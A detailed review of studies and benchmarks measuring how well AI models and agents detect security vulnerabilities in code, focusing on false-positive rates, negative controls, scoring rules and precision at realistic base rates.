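The judge gave no positive verdict on any patched companion for any of the eight agents. The scoring rule guaranteed this perfect record on the 265 negative controls.

A report gets a positive verdict only if it describes the target flaw and the code contains that flaw. A correctly repaired companion doesn't contain it, so the verdict must be negative whatever the report contains. An agent could submit the same report for both versions, get credit on the flawed change, wrongly insist that the flaw was still there after the repair, and still have no positive verdicts on the companions. The absence of positive verdicts on the companions therefore shows that the judge recognised the repairs, but not that the agents did.

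Yang and colleagues explain this and call the result a narrow check. To measure false alarms about the target, a judge would have to decide only whether the report claims that the removed flaw is present, and the saved verdicts do not record that. The researchers write that agents often produce nearly identical findings for a change and its companion, so such false alarms probably occur. Li and colleagues count them in their target-only scoring, described in the previous section.

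The agents' precision is also unknown, because nobody checked whether their other findings were right. One OpenSSL patch made the program reject a certain value if it was too long. GLM 5.3 then reported that the program would leave some memory unset if the value was too short. The reported flaw is clearly different from the original, but the study does not establish whether it is real.

The number of findings gives some indirect evidence that the agents did not ignore the repairs. Seven of the eight agents reported 4% to 31% fewer problems after the repair, although the decrease for Sonnet 5 and the increase for MiniMax M3 were not statistically clear. The agents do not seem to have made less effort on the repaired changes, which were similar in size to the flawed ones and about which they wrote slightly more text.

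A more informative comparison uses cases where an agent reported exactly one problem in the flawed change. When that problem was the target flaw, the agent reported nothing on the repaired change 44% of the time, compared with 16% when it was something else. This difference would be expected if agents correctly diagnosed some flaws and stopped reporting them once they were fixed. In the other 56% of cases where the agent had found the target flaw, it still reported something on the repaired change, which could have been the old flaw, a different real one or a mistake.

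In 92% of the companion reports that had any findings, the agents named a file that had held the flaw. This isn't necessarily an error, since the change under review directs attention to those files. But a test that gave credit for location alone would have counted the removed flaw as detected in about 75% of the companion reviews.

### Benign controls in MalPR-Bench

A slightly earlier benchmark, MalPR-Bench, does have a false-positive rate. In *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 89 vulnerable changes and 50 benign ones that contain the complete fix. Their reviewing system, PRGuard, wrongly blocked five of the 50 benign changes (10%) when it ran on GPT-5.5 and four (8%) when it ran on DeepSeek v4-pro. On a set of 63 vulnerable changes, it blocked 43 with GPT-5.5 and 49 with DeepSeek v4-pro. The commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked none of the six benign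 changes that the researchers gave it, but six are too few to establish a low rate.

The false-alarm rate includes only blocks, so it leaves out mistaken comments that PRGuard makes without blocking a change. A block counts as false even if the reviewer has found some other real flaw.

Most of the controls may also be fairly easy. In 37 of the pairs, the benign change was a real fix, and the researchers made the vulnerable change by removing a protection that the fix had added. With DeepSeek, PRGuard blocked 33 of these vulnerable changes and three of the benign ones, a difference of 81 percentage points. But a reviewer could do well on these pairs by objecting to any change that removes a check and approving any that adds one. In the seven pairs where the vulnerable change was an incomplete fix, PRGuard blocked four vulnerable changes and one benign one.

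### What changed between the studies

| Study | Systems | Code available | What counts as success on vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Small fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | One function | The verdict |
| Lu and Lagaisse | Older detectors, open models of up to 32 billion parameters | One function | The verdict |
| Lu and colleagues | Ten models, including Grok-4 | A function and its surroundings | The verdict and the cause |
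| Chen and colleagues | PRGuard, CodeRabbit | A change and related code | The verdict, with the cause scored separately |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight agents | A change and the whole repository | An explanation of the target |

The difference between the 3% in PrimeVul and the 78% in SecPRBench shouldn't be read as progress, because almost everything changed between the first row and the last. In particular, the 3% is a share of pairs, while the 78% is recall on vulnerable code alone. Some comparisons within the studies are more informative.

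Newer models find more targets. When GPT-5.6 sol and GPT-6 sol reviewed the same changes in SecPRBench with the same scaffold and reasoning effort, GPT-6 sol found 58 targets that the older model missed, and missed only four that the older model found. It also reported more on repaired code, with an average of 2.7 findings per repaired companion compared with 1.2. If only the first finding in each report counts, the older model found between 43.8% and 46.4% of the targets and the newer one between 44.9% and 57.0%. These are ranges because the judge did not always record which finding earned credit. Part of the newer model's advantage may therefore come from listing more possibilities.

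Scaffolds built for security work also changed how much the models reported. Anthropic's Defending Code scaffold raised Opus 5.5's recall by 7.7 points on the cases it completed, but it also raised the number of findings per flawed change from 2.5 to 8.4. OpenAI's Codex Security lowered GPT-5.6 sol's recall by 8.3 points and reported fewer findings. Without a measure of precision, it is impossible to say which scaffold a developer should prefer. Each scaffold also came with different prompts and a different budget, so the comparisons reflect the combined effect of all three.

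The effect of scoring is easier to isolate, because Lu and colleagues scored the same answers with and without counting the explanation. Requiring the right cause lowered the leading models' F1 scores considerably. In the same study, naming the type of flaw in the prompt raised the share of correct verdicts only from 51.4% to 53.6%, but reduced the share of correct verdicts that had wrong reasoning from 34.6% to 26.1%.

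The effect of repository access is harder to assess. Chen and colleagues compared PRGuard with a version that saw only the change, on 12 cases where the flaw was a missing protection. The full system blocked six changes with GPT-5.5 and five with DeepSeek, while the restricted version blocked one and none. But the full system also had extra stages and stored knowledge about typical flaws, so the gain may not come from repository access alone. All 12 changes were vulnerable, so the comparison can't show whether the full system also blocks more safe code. Access alone was not enough in a small trial with OpenAI's Codex agent, which could search the whole repository. On three flaws where the decisive evidence was in a similar but unconnected part of the program, the agent blocked the change in four of six runs but never gave the right reason.

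Memory of published fixes doesn't clearly explain the recent results either. For five of the models in SecPRBench, Yang and colleagues could compare results on flaws fixed before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. Four models did somewhat worse on the later flaws and one did slightly better, but none of the differences was statistically clear.

These studies don't show whether newer agents raise fewer false alarms about flaws that have been fixed. Yang and colleagues have released the agents' reports on all 265 companions, so other researchers could still grade them for such false alarms.

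## Safe code that looks dangerous

Safe lookalikes are less likely than patched twins to have other, undiscovered flaws, because their designers usually write a short program around one risky pattern and include a specific reason why it does no harm. The designers can therefore be surer of the right answer. Lookalikes also resemble the false alarms that security teams sort through, most of which come from automatic tools that flag suspicious patterns.

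### A list that discards the user's input

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a benchmark of small Java programs, about half of them safe. In April 2026, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported how a range of models judged one of the safe programs. Fort founded AISLE, a company with its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

The program takes text from a user and later builds a database query. If the user's text reached the query, an attacker could alter what the query does, a flaw called SQL injection. But the text first goes into a list:

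| Step | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add the word "safe" | "safe" |
| Add the user's text | "safe", user's text |
| Add the word "moresafe" | "safe", user's text, "moresafe" |
| Remove the first item | user's text, "moresafe" |
| Copy the second item into the query | unchanged |

The query always gets the word "moresafe", never the user's text. The user's text was the second item until the removal shifted the items, and a model that loses track of this will report a flaw. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so, stating confidently that the program returns the user's text.

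Fort's detailed results cover 33 models:

- Six were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-20b.
- Two were inconsistent. Qwen3 32B was right in three runs of four and o4-mini in one of three.
- Fort graded Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as partly right or borderline. Sonnet 4.6, for example, traced the list correctly but still led with a warning of critical SQL injection.
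- GPT-5.4 Pro's result was unclear, because its reasoning was right and its answer contradicted it.
- The other 20 were wrong, including GPT-4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-OSS-120b.

The results only partly support Fort's view that they show something close to inverse scaling, with small, cheap models beating large ones. GPT-OSS-20b beat the larger GPT-OSS model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best Claude model was Opus 4.6, the newest large one in the test. The test also used a single program, and most of the models were run on it only once.

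The test also had no vulnerable version of the program, so a model that called everything safe would have passed. Qwen3 32B was right in most of its runs on this program, but in another of AISLE's tests it called a flawed function robust.

*OpenAnt* (2026) warns that OWASP's programs are probably in the training data of modern models and contain cues to the type of flaw. Knowing the type doesn't reveal whether the flaw is real, though. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) gave three models only the programs' file names and asked which programs were vulnerable. The models were right 50% to 52% of the time, so they had apparently not memorised the answers by name.

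### The Deception Benchmark

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, released a far larger set of lookalikes, the Deception Benchmark, in September 2026. According to AWS's *The state of AI for security*, it has 14,822 samples in 16 programming languages and covers more than 70 types of weakness. AWS scores 9,695 of the samples and mixes in 5,127 unscored ones. It also keeps the labels secret, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test.

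The scored samples include 6,988 code-level challenges. Each has a vulnerable version and a safe version, which both look suspicious and differ by a subtle fix. In one of AWS's examples, a web program puts user input into a database query. The safe version uses a parameterized query, which makes the database treat the input as data rather than as a command.

The other 2,707 samples keep the code the same and change the setting it runs in. For example, a program might let an attacker make the server send requests to private machines, but a network rule in one deployment blocks those requests. The model receives the context that PrimeVul's single functions often lack, and has to use it.

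AWS wrote all the samples for the benchmark, so no model could have learned them from public code. AWS tested each sample on leading models and made it harder if they classified it correctly. *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AWS left out the samples that models could easily classify.

Labels for nearly 10,000 tricky programs are bound to contain mistakes, so AWS audited them. Several reviewers judged each sample without seeing one another's answers or the reasoning behind the original label. Disagreements went to an adjudication step, and people reviewed any that it didn't resolve. AWS moved every sample with a disputed label to the unscored pool instead of correcting the label. It repeated the process until reviewers contested fewer than 3% of the scored samples.

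People then checked 100 randomly chosen scored samples and found no errors, so the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far too low to explain the results below. But the audit also removes programs on which careful reviewers disagree, and these are common in real code.

### Results under two prompts

AWS tested 12 models from five providers on every sample, using two prompts. In one, it asked directly for a verdict, and in the other, it asked for a proof of exploit, an explanation of how an attacker could use the flaw. The models answered in a single pass without tools, and nobody ran the proofs.

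AWS published the false-positive rate (FPR) and the share of real flaws missed. The net score, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, follows from them.

| Model | Direct: FPR | Direct: missed | Direct: net | Proof: FPR | Proof: missed | Proof: net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 6.6 | 58.6% | 23.1% | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.8% | 1.3% | 10.9 | 63.6% | 12.4% | 24.0 |
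| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 17.5 | 10.1% | 33.6% | 56.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 14.7 | 10.2% | 44.2% | 45.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.1% | 0.0% | 7.9 | 22.4% | 26.3% | 51.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 8.6 | 42.7% | 7.0% | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | 0.9% | 13.6 | 32.0% | 16.8% | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95.7% | 0.2% | 4.1 | 32.5% | 16.4% | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 53.3 | 24.9% | 16.8% | 58.3 |
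| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.7% | 2.2% | 23.1 | 31.8% | 19.2% | 49.0 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 89.2% | 1.2% | 9.6 | 45.2% | 15.5% | 39.3 |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 1.0 | 49.3% | 20.6% | 30.1 |

With the direct prompt, the models flagged between 41% and 99% of the safe code. They found at least 94.8% of the real flaws, although AWS wrote "up to 95 percent". A test with only vulnerable samples would have ranked Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 joint first with perfect scores. Precision was mostly in the mid-50s, hardly better than the roughly 50% a model would get by flagging everything.

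Asking for a proof of exploit cut false-positive rates by 17 to 74 percentage points, but the models then missed 7% to 44% of the real flaws. AWS considers rates below 10% for both false positives and missed flaws the minimum standard for production use, and no model met it with either prompt. AWS says the models did worse on the samples with different deployment settings than on the code-level ones, flagging the code and ignoring the network rule next to it.

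### A different threshold or better judgement?

The second prompt may have helped by making models analyse the code better, or only by making them require stronger suspicion before reporting a flaw.

The net score rules out the simplest version of the second explanation, that GPT-5.4 dropped alarms at random. Its false-positive rate fell from 81% to about 10%. Dropping seven of every eight alarms at random would have had the same effect, but it would also have cut sensitivity from 98.5% to about 12%, and sensitivity fell only to 66.4%. The model withdrew a much larger share of its alarms about safe code than about vulnerable code, so its net score rose from 17.5 to 56.3 points. Opus 5's net score rose only from 53.3 to 58.3, because its false-positive rate fell by 16.6 points while its sensitivity fell by 11.6.

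But a higher net score doesn't prove better judgement, because a model that flags nearly everything can't score well however much it understands. Opus 4.8 flagged 95.7% of safe code with the direct prompt, so its net score could not have exceeded 4.3, and it scored 4.1. When it did call code safe, it was right about 95% of the time. The model could evidently tell some safe code from vulnerable code, but it flagged code so readily that this ability barely affected its verdicts.

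Signal detection theory has a measure, *d′*, that is meant to separate the two effects. It assumes that a model's suspicion follows one bell curve for safe code and another of equal width for vulnerable code, and it measures the distance between their centres in standard deviations. Moving the threshold doesn't change *d′*. Calculated from AWS's table, *d′* rises from 1.3 to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but falls from 1.8 to 1.6 for Opus 5 and from 0.9 to 0.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models missed no flaws with the direct prompt, which makes their *d′* infinite. Across the other ten, the average hardly changes.

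The result assumes bell curves and depends heavily on very small miss rates, but the table is consistent with the prompt mostly changing how readily models report flaws. GPT-5.4 is the model most likely to have really improved in judgement.

The large effect of the prompt also weakens AWS's claim that the benchmark measures a model's intrinsic understanding. GPT-5.4 had the same training in both runs, but a developer who tested it only with the direct prompt would have concluded that it could hardly recognise safe code.

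The rates don't describe ordinary code either. AWS kept the samples that leading models got wrong, so a model with a false-positive rate of 90% here could have a much lower one on everyday programs. This filtering may also distort the ranking. OpenAI's models got worse with each release, from a net score of 56.3 for GPT-5.4 to 18.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol with the second prompt. The decline could be real, but if AWS used the newer models to select the samples, that would have lowered their scores in particular.

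### Would more passes help?

Commercial tools rarely rely on one pass. They let a model search the code, use tools and check its findings. AWS didn't test such systems, but it doubts that they would solve the problem. A model can check whether an attack succeeds, but no equivalent test confirms that code is safe. AWS therefore argues that extra passes repeat the same judgement, and that they "won't add the missing knowledge" if the model can't recognise an effective protection.

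Xiong and Zhang's study partially tests this argument. Static analysers search source code for suspicious patterns without running it, and four of them together flagged 98.3% of the safe programs in the OWASP benchmark. The study then used language models to classify the alarms as true or false, either in a single pass or inside an agent that could open other files and run searches.

Claude Sonnet 4's false-positive rate on the safe programs was 23.0% in a single pass and 6.3% in an agent called SWE-agent. With the agent, GPT-5's rate fell from 20.4% to 14.1%, while DeepSeek Chat's rose from 11.2% to 13.1%.

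The Claude agent also dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%, so its figures are weaker evidence against AWS than they first appear. Xiong and Zhang don't report how many real flaws Claude dismissed in a single pass, so the agent's figures may partly reflect a greater readiness to dismiss alarms. The agent wrongly dismissed about 1% of SQL injections but 77% of the cases of weak cryptography and 85% of those of weak hashing. Judging the cryptography and hashing cases depends on knowing which algorithms are still considered strong, and tracing data through a program doesn't reveal this, which fits AWS's argument.

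A second experiment reports both kinds of error. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 alarms from real Java projects, and by their labels 31 were false and 19 real. Some runs failed, so the percentages rest on slightly different cases:

| Model | Setup | False alarms dismissed | Real flaws dismissed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single pass | 61% | 26% | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | OpenHands agent | 68% | 11% | 57 |
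| DeepSeek Chat | Single pass | 68% | 58% | 10 |
| DeepSeek Chat | OpenHands agent | 39% | 0% | 39 |
| GPT-5 | Single pass | 86% | 57% | 29 |
| GPT-5 | OpenHands agent | 93% | 67% | 27 |

GPT-5 in OpenHands dismissed the highest share of false alarms on these Java projects, at 93%, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. OpenHands made GPT-5 more likely to dismiss alarms but no better at telling real flaws from false alarms. Claude and DeepSeek did get better at this, although judging just a few alarms differently would change these numbers considerably.

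The clearest evidence against AWS comes from 50 alarms in C and C++ projects whose flaws developers fixed 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's knowledge cutoff. In a single pass, Claude recognised 8 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one of the 28 real ones. Running in SWE-agent, it recognised 21 of the false alarms and again wrongly dismissed one real one. If Claude had only become more willing to dismiss alarms, it would normally have dismissed more real ones too.

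Xiong and Zhang then gave Claude the same files the agent had opened during its successful runs, but all at once. Claude again recognised only 8 false alarms, so the benefit came from working through the evidence in steps rather than from having more text.

But many of these alarms were simple to settle. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to work in several steps, it lost 14 correct answers, 12 of them on alarms about supposedly unused variables. A search that finds the variable in use proves such an alarm false, so some judgements that code is fine can be checked definitively. Deciding whether a network rule blocks every route of attack is harder.

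Feiglin and Dar (2026) report much weaker results from agents in *SASTBENCH*. They collected 299 real vulnerabilities and a set of alarms from the analyser Semgrep. After filtering out the alarms most likely to be real, they treated the remaining 2,438 as false. They prefer such alarms to patched versions of vulnerable code because a patch can draw attention to the fix and make the safe version easier to recognise. Nobody checked the alarms one by one, so a few of those treated as false may be real.

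| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Recall | False-positive rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant lines only, no tools | 69% | 58% | 11 |
| Simple agent | 57% | 43% | 13 |
| Agent with a prompt by a security researcher | 58% | 35% | 23 |
| OpenHands | 79% | 72% | 7 |

(The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracy and recall that Feiglin and Dar report.) With access to the whole repository, Gemini flagged less code but was hardly better at telling vulnerable code from safe code. The security researcher's prompt helped more and gave the best overall result of any setup in the study, but only 17% of the agent's reports were correct with it.

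Feiglin and Dar also trained simple classifiers on a numerical summary of each sample, to see whether real flaws and Semgrep alarms differed in superficial ways. The best classifier reached a correlation of 0.26 with the right answers on unseen repositories, compared with 0.15 for the best agent on the full set. They describe this as limited success, but it shows that the two sources differ in recognisable ways, which a future system could learn to raise its score.

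AWS's argument therefore describes some agents well, but it is too broad as a prediction about agents in general. More steps helped Claude when it could look up a fact that settled the question. They hurt DeepSeek in 145 of the OWASP programs, where it correctly dismissed an alarm in a single pass and then wrongly confirmed it in SWE-agent. The agent had moved from the reported problem to others, such as error messages that reveal internal details or cookies without recommended settings. Some of these criticisms may have been fair, but none supported the alarm it was asked to judge.

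### How an analyser's notes change the verdict

In these experiments, a model starts from a tool's warning, which might bias the model's verdict. *Trusting the Tool* measures this with PrimeVul pairs. The researchers wrote an analyser that lists a function's risky operations and the checks that protect them, then altered some of its notes. They created false alarms by marking a check as missing from a repaired function, and false assurances by marking the missing check as present in a vulnerable one. For comparison, the model also judged the same functions with true notes about the same operations.

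The false alarms did not make any of the 11 model configurations significantly less accurate. DeepSeek's deepseek-chat correctly cleared 67% of the repaired functions when they carried true notes and 79% when they carried false alarms, apparently because the warnings led it to look for the check and find it.

False assurances were more dangerous. They lowered deepseek-chat's detection rate for vulnerable functions from 75% to 64%, and lowered the rates of glm-5.2 and kimi-k3 by 19 percentage points each. The researchers had predicted this asymmetry before testing seven more models, and it held on average, but not for kimi-k2.6. Models that flag nearly everything are hard to sway in either direction.

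The difference seems to come mainly from which claims the models check. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. It also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so its rejection of false alarms partly reflects a general tendency to reject warnings.

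These results also bear on AWS's argument, because a separate check adds a pass without adding any code to read. On 300 new pairs, deepseek-chat first verified every note, then judged the function with the refuted notes marked. Its detection rate under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. The gain for a second model, qwen-plus, was half as large and not statistically clear.

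Other changes had mixed results. When deepseek-chat first judged each function without notes and then reconsidered with them, its accuracy with true notes rose by about 5 points, but this helped little when the notes gave false assurances. In an earlier trial on 30 pairs, deepseek-chat judged 10 correctly without notes and 9 when it had to reconsider its verdict in light of the analyser's concerns. Five of the seven verdicts it changed were new false alarms about repaired code. Rewording the notes as claims to verify at first raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new pairs detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance.

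The researchers created all the notes themselves, and a reader could refute each false one by reading the function. Wrong assurances from a commercial analyser might depend on code elsewhere in the program and be harder to catch.

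## From a false-alarm rate to a pile of false reports

In most of the tests described so far, about half the programs are vulnerable. Serious flaws are far rarer in real code, so a false-positive rate that looks tolerable on a benchmark can leave a security team with thousands of false reports.

### Precision and the base rate

If *s* is a detector's sensitivity, *f* its false-positive rate and *b* the base rate, then

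precision = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the share of all items that are both vulnerable and flagged by the detector, and the denominator is the share of all items that it flags. The formula is a form of Bayes' theorem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Stefan Axelsson (2000) applied it to intrusion detection, the monitoring of computers for signs of an attack. Attacks are a tiny part of what such a system monitors, and Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in its performance.

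Suppose a company scans 35,000 files, about as many as the FreeBSD operating system's kernel has, and 35 of them have a serious flaw. Two detectors each find 90% of the flawed files, but one also flags 10% of the sound files, while the other flags 0.1%.

| | False-positive rate 10% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | about 32 | about 32 |
| False reports | about 3,500 | about 35 |
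| Precision on the 35,000 files | 0.9% | 47% |
| Precision on a half-and-half benchmark | 90% | 99.9% |

The two detectors score 10 points apart on the benchmark, and both look good. In the scan, the first produces about 111 false reports for every correct one, while the second produces about one.

Better sensitivity would hardly help the first detector. If it found all 35 flawed files, its precision would rise only from 0.89% to 0.99%. Cutting its false-positive rate to 1% would raise precision to about 8%. To reach 90% precision, it could flag no more than three or four of the 34,965 sound files.

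The formula works only with a false-positive rate measured on the kind of code the detector will scan, so AWS's rates for its deliberately difficult programs would not be suitable.

### Misses at a fixed false-positive rate

Ding and colleagues designed PrimeVul's main measure with this problem in mind. The detector gives each function a score, and the tester sets the cut-off so that the detector flags at most 0.5% of the safe functions. The measure is the share of vulnerable functions the detector misses at that cut-off, so lower is better. A detector can't improve its result just by flagging more code, because the limit on false alarms is fixed.

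With false alarms limited to 0.5%, UniXcoder missed about 90% of the flaws. At PrimeVul's base rate of about 3%, finding the other 10% would give a precision of about 38%. In the 35,000-file example, the same detector would find three or four of the flawed files and raise about 175 false alarms, for a precision of 2%. That limit is therefore too loose when flaws are that rare.

The measure also needs a graded score. If a chat model answers only "vulnerable" or "safe", the tester has no cut-off to adjust and gets whatever false-positive rate the prompt produces.

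Very low rates are also hard to measure. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* safe items, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 safe items with no false alarms, but MalPR-Bench, the code-review benchmark described earlier, has only 50 safe items.

### Eleven tools on 24 projects

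In a real project, nobody knows which files are sound, so researchers can't measure the false-positive rate directly. But they can check the reports and calculate the false discovery rate, which is the share of reports that are false, or one minus precision.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, did this for 24 open-source projects and modules, including parts of the Linux kernel. They ran two general coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code), five specialised tools built around language models, and four traditional analysers. The tools looked for one type of flaw in each project, such as memory leaks in the image editor ImageMagick. Where a tool gave more than 300 warnings on a project, the researchers sampled 300. The specialised tools in this table ran on GPT-5.4:

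| Tool | Kind | Warnings | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | General agent | 44 | 20% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | General agent | 131 | 79% |
| IRIS | Specialised, Java | 268 | 79% |
| RepoAudit | Specialised, C and C++ | 453 | 95% |
| KNighter | Specialised, C and C++ | 270 | 96% |
| INFERROI | Specialised, Java | 1,068 | 96% |
| LLMDFA | Specialised, Java | 10 | 100% |
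| CodeQL | Traditional | 6,874 | 85% |
| Clang Static Analyzer | Traditional, C and C++ | 345 | 86% |
| SpotBugs | Traditional, Java | 1,008 | 86% |
| Semgrep | Traditional | 369 | 93% |

Codex gave a third as many warnings as Claude Code but found more real flaws, 35 compared with 28. But in a separate test on 265 known vulnerabilities, Claude Code found 72% and Codex 62%, and the whole difference came from Java. CodeQL's sampled warnings included 125 real flaws, more than the two agents found together, though a developer would have had to read 704 false warnings to find them.

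Li and colleagues suggest that Codex did better because it worked harder on each warning, making 32 tool calls per warning to Claude Code's 21. But an agent that drops doubtful findings without reporting them will also make many calls per warning, and Codex made only about half as many calls overall (1,415 compared with 2,702). The transcripts are better evidence, because in them Claude Code often reported a suspicious place before it had fully checked whether the problem could occur.

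Codex also labelled the warnings as real or false, and it might have favoured its own. The researchers checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94%. They sampled up to five real and five false warnings per tool and project. Codex never had more than five of either kind in any project, so the check should have covered all of its warnings.

The projects contain about 25 million lines of code in total, and Claude Code gave 103 false warnings. That is a tiny number for so much code, yet nearly four in five of its warnings were wrong. (The agents spent only about a quarter of an hour on each project, so they can have read only a small part of it.)

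False warnings also come in clusters. CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings about the multimedia package GPAC, and 4,827 of them had the same cause. GPAC's developers had written certain functions so that they never return an empty result, but CodeQL gave a warning each time the calling code didn't check for one. A developer who knew this could dismiss all 4,827 at once, so the number of false reports can exaggerate the work they cause.

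Other false warnings take longer to dismiss. Claude Code reported that a function in the Linux kernel could fail without releasing memory it had reserved. Its caller released the memory in that case, but Claude Code hadn't followed the code that far. The tool had similarly failed to follow code across functions or files in 15% of the false warnings that the researchers classified, and had mistaken a harmless operation for a dangerous one in 63%.

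### AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel

The 35,000 files in the worked example match the number in a scan that AISLE ran in April 2026. Fort's *System Over Model* describes the scanner, nano-analyzer, which is deliberately simple. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, first writes a note on each file, including where untrusted data enters it. The model then searches the file for flaws and reviews each suspected flaw several times, using keyword searches of the rest of the code. The kernel scan took ten hours, and all of the company's experiments that weekend cost less than $100.

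Hundreds of findings survived the scanner's own review. The company ranked them by confidence and used coding assistants to help it look closely at only the top 30 to 40. Fort writes that a number of these were real. By the time of the post, a FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one bug, and FreeBSD's security team was investigating a possible memory-corruption flaw about 26 years old.

Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real bugs, so the precision is unknown even at the top of the list. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000, the scanner accepted findings in fewer than 3% of the files, which puts a limit on its false-positive rate. That rate would be low in any of the tests described earlier, though most kernel files are easier to clear than patched versions of vulnerable code. The list was still long enough that the company closely reviewed only a small part of it.

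Reading only the top of a ranked list is similar to PrimeVul's fixed cut-off, except that the reviewers' time sets the limit. It should raise precision if real flaws tend to get higher confidence scores than false alarms, but the reviewers will miss any real flaws further down.

### An independent rerun

A researcher who blogs under a pseudonym, clearbluejar, in *System Over Model, Tested*, ran the same scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files that handle requests from other computers. One of them contained CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. The test used two models that anyone can download:

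| Findings | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected after the search | 157 | 173 |
| Accepted after the scanner's review | 30 | 21 |
| Left after an added check | 5 | 4 |

clearbluejar checked all 30 of Gemma's accepted findings against the code and judged one to be a real defect, which could make part of the kernel wait forever for itself. Neither model's accepted list included CVE-2026-4747. Gemma had described a length check that the code didn't contain. gpt-oss-20b judged the finding valid in one round of review and uncertain in two, so the scanner dropped it.

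The misses were partly bad luck. In repeat runs, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 scans of that file, and gpt-oss-20b accepted it in 11 of 14 reviews. The false reports seem to be a more lasting problem, although clearbluejar describes only one full scan with each model.

In the added check, the same model judges whether an attacker could reach the reported problem, and rejects findings that are in unused code or involve data whose size the program already limits. This cut Gemma's list from 30 findings to 5. The known flaw passed the check in all five runs, but clearbluejar had to supply it separately because it wasn't among the 30.

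The check reduced the amount of reading, but it may not have improved precision. clearbluejar doesn't say whether the one real defect was among the five reports that survived. Precision rose from 3% to 20% if it was, and fell to zero if it wasn't. clearbluejar describes the survivors as "reachable but bounded", which suggests that they were mostly or entirely false alarms.

The same post reports a small test in which five setups (four models, one run in two modes) judged the file with CVE-2026-4747 and its patched version. All five flagged the vulnerable version, and four cleared the patched one. The exception was Gemma 4 31B, which cleared it in all six repeats.

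Gemma therefore passed this negative control six times out of seven, while 29 of the 30 findings it accepted in the larger scan were false. These results are compatible because the pair tests whether the model detects one particular repair, whereas the scan covered about 20,000 lines of code where it could falsely report other flaws.

The rerun also produced far more reports per file than AISLE's scan. At Gemma's rate, the full kernel would have yielded about 21,000 accepted findings instead of hundreds. The two runs used different models, and code that handles network requests probably prompts more reports than most kernel code. A false-alarm rate measured on one part of a program may therefore poorly predict the rate in the rest.

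Giving a model more code to search can also lead it to focus on the wrong part. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the security company behind the Semgrep analyser gave models either the function containing CVE-2026-4747 or the whole file. With only the function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified it as the source of the flaw in all eight runs. With the whole file, GPT-5.4 made it the main finding in two of eight runs and the other two models never did, although Opus mentioned it as a secondary finding in seven. The prompt told the models to find "the vulnerability", which implies that there is one, and Semgrep did not measure how many of the other findings were false.

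### Shares confirmed after review

Companies that use AI to find flaws in code often publish the share of findings that reviewers confirmed. This share is the precision among the findings chosen for review. Calculating a false-positive rate would also require a count of the sound code that the model examined and did not flag.

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic, which has used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to scan open-source software. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for 2 November 2026:

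| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Findings that the firms confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Findings that Anthropic or the firms reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls the confirmed share, 94.2%, the "true positive rate". Here the term means the precision of the reviewed findings, though it usually means sensitivity.

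The 94.2% can't simply be applied to the other 31,590 candidates, because the firms didn't review a random sample. Anthropic prioritizes findings of high or critical severity. Precision over the whole list could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the unreviewed candidates are valid, to 99%, if all of them are. The true figure is presumably well inside that range. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before triage, so some are probably much weaker than others.

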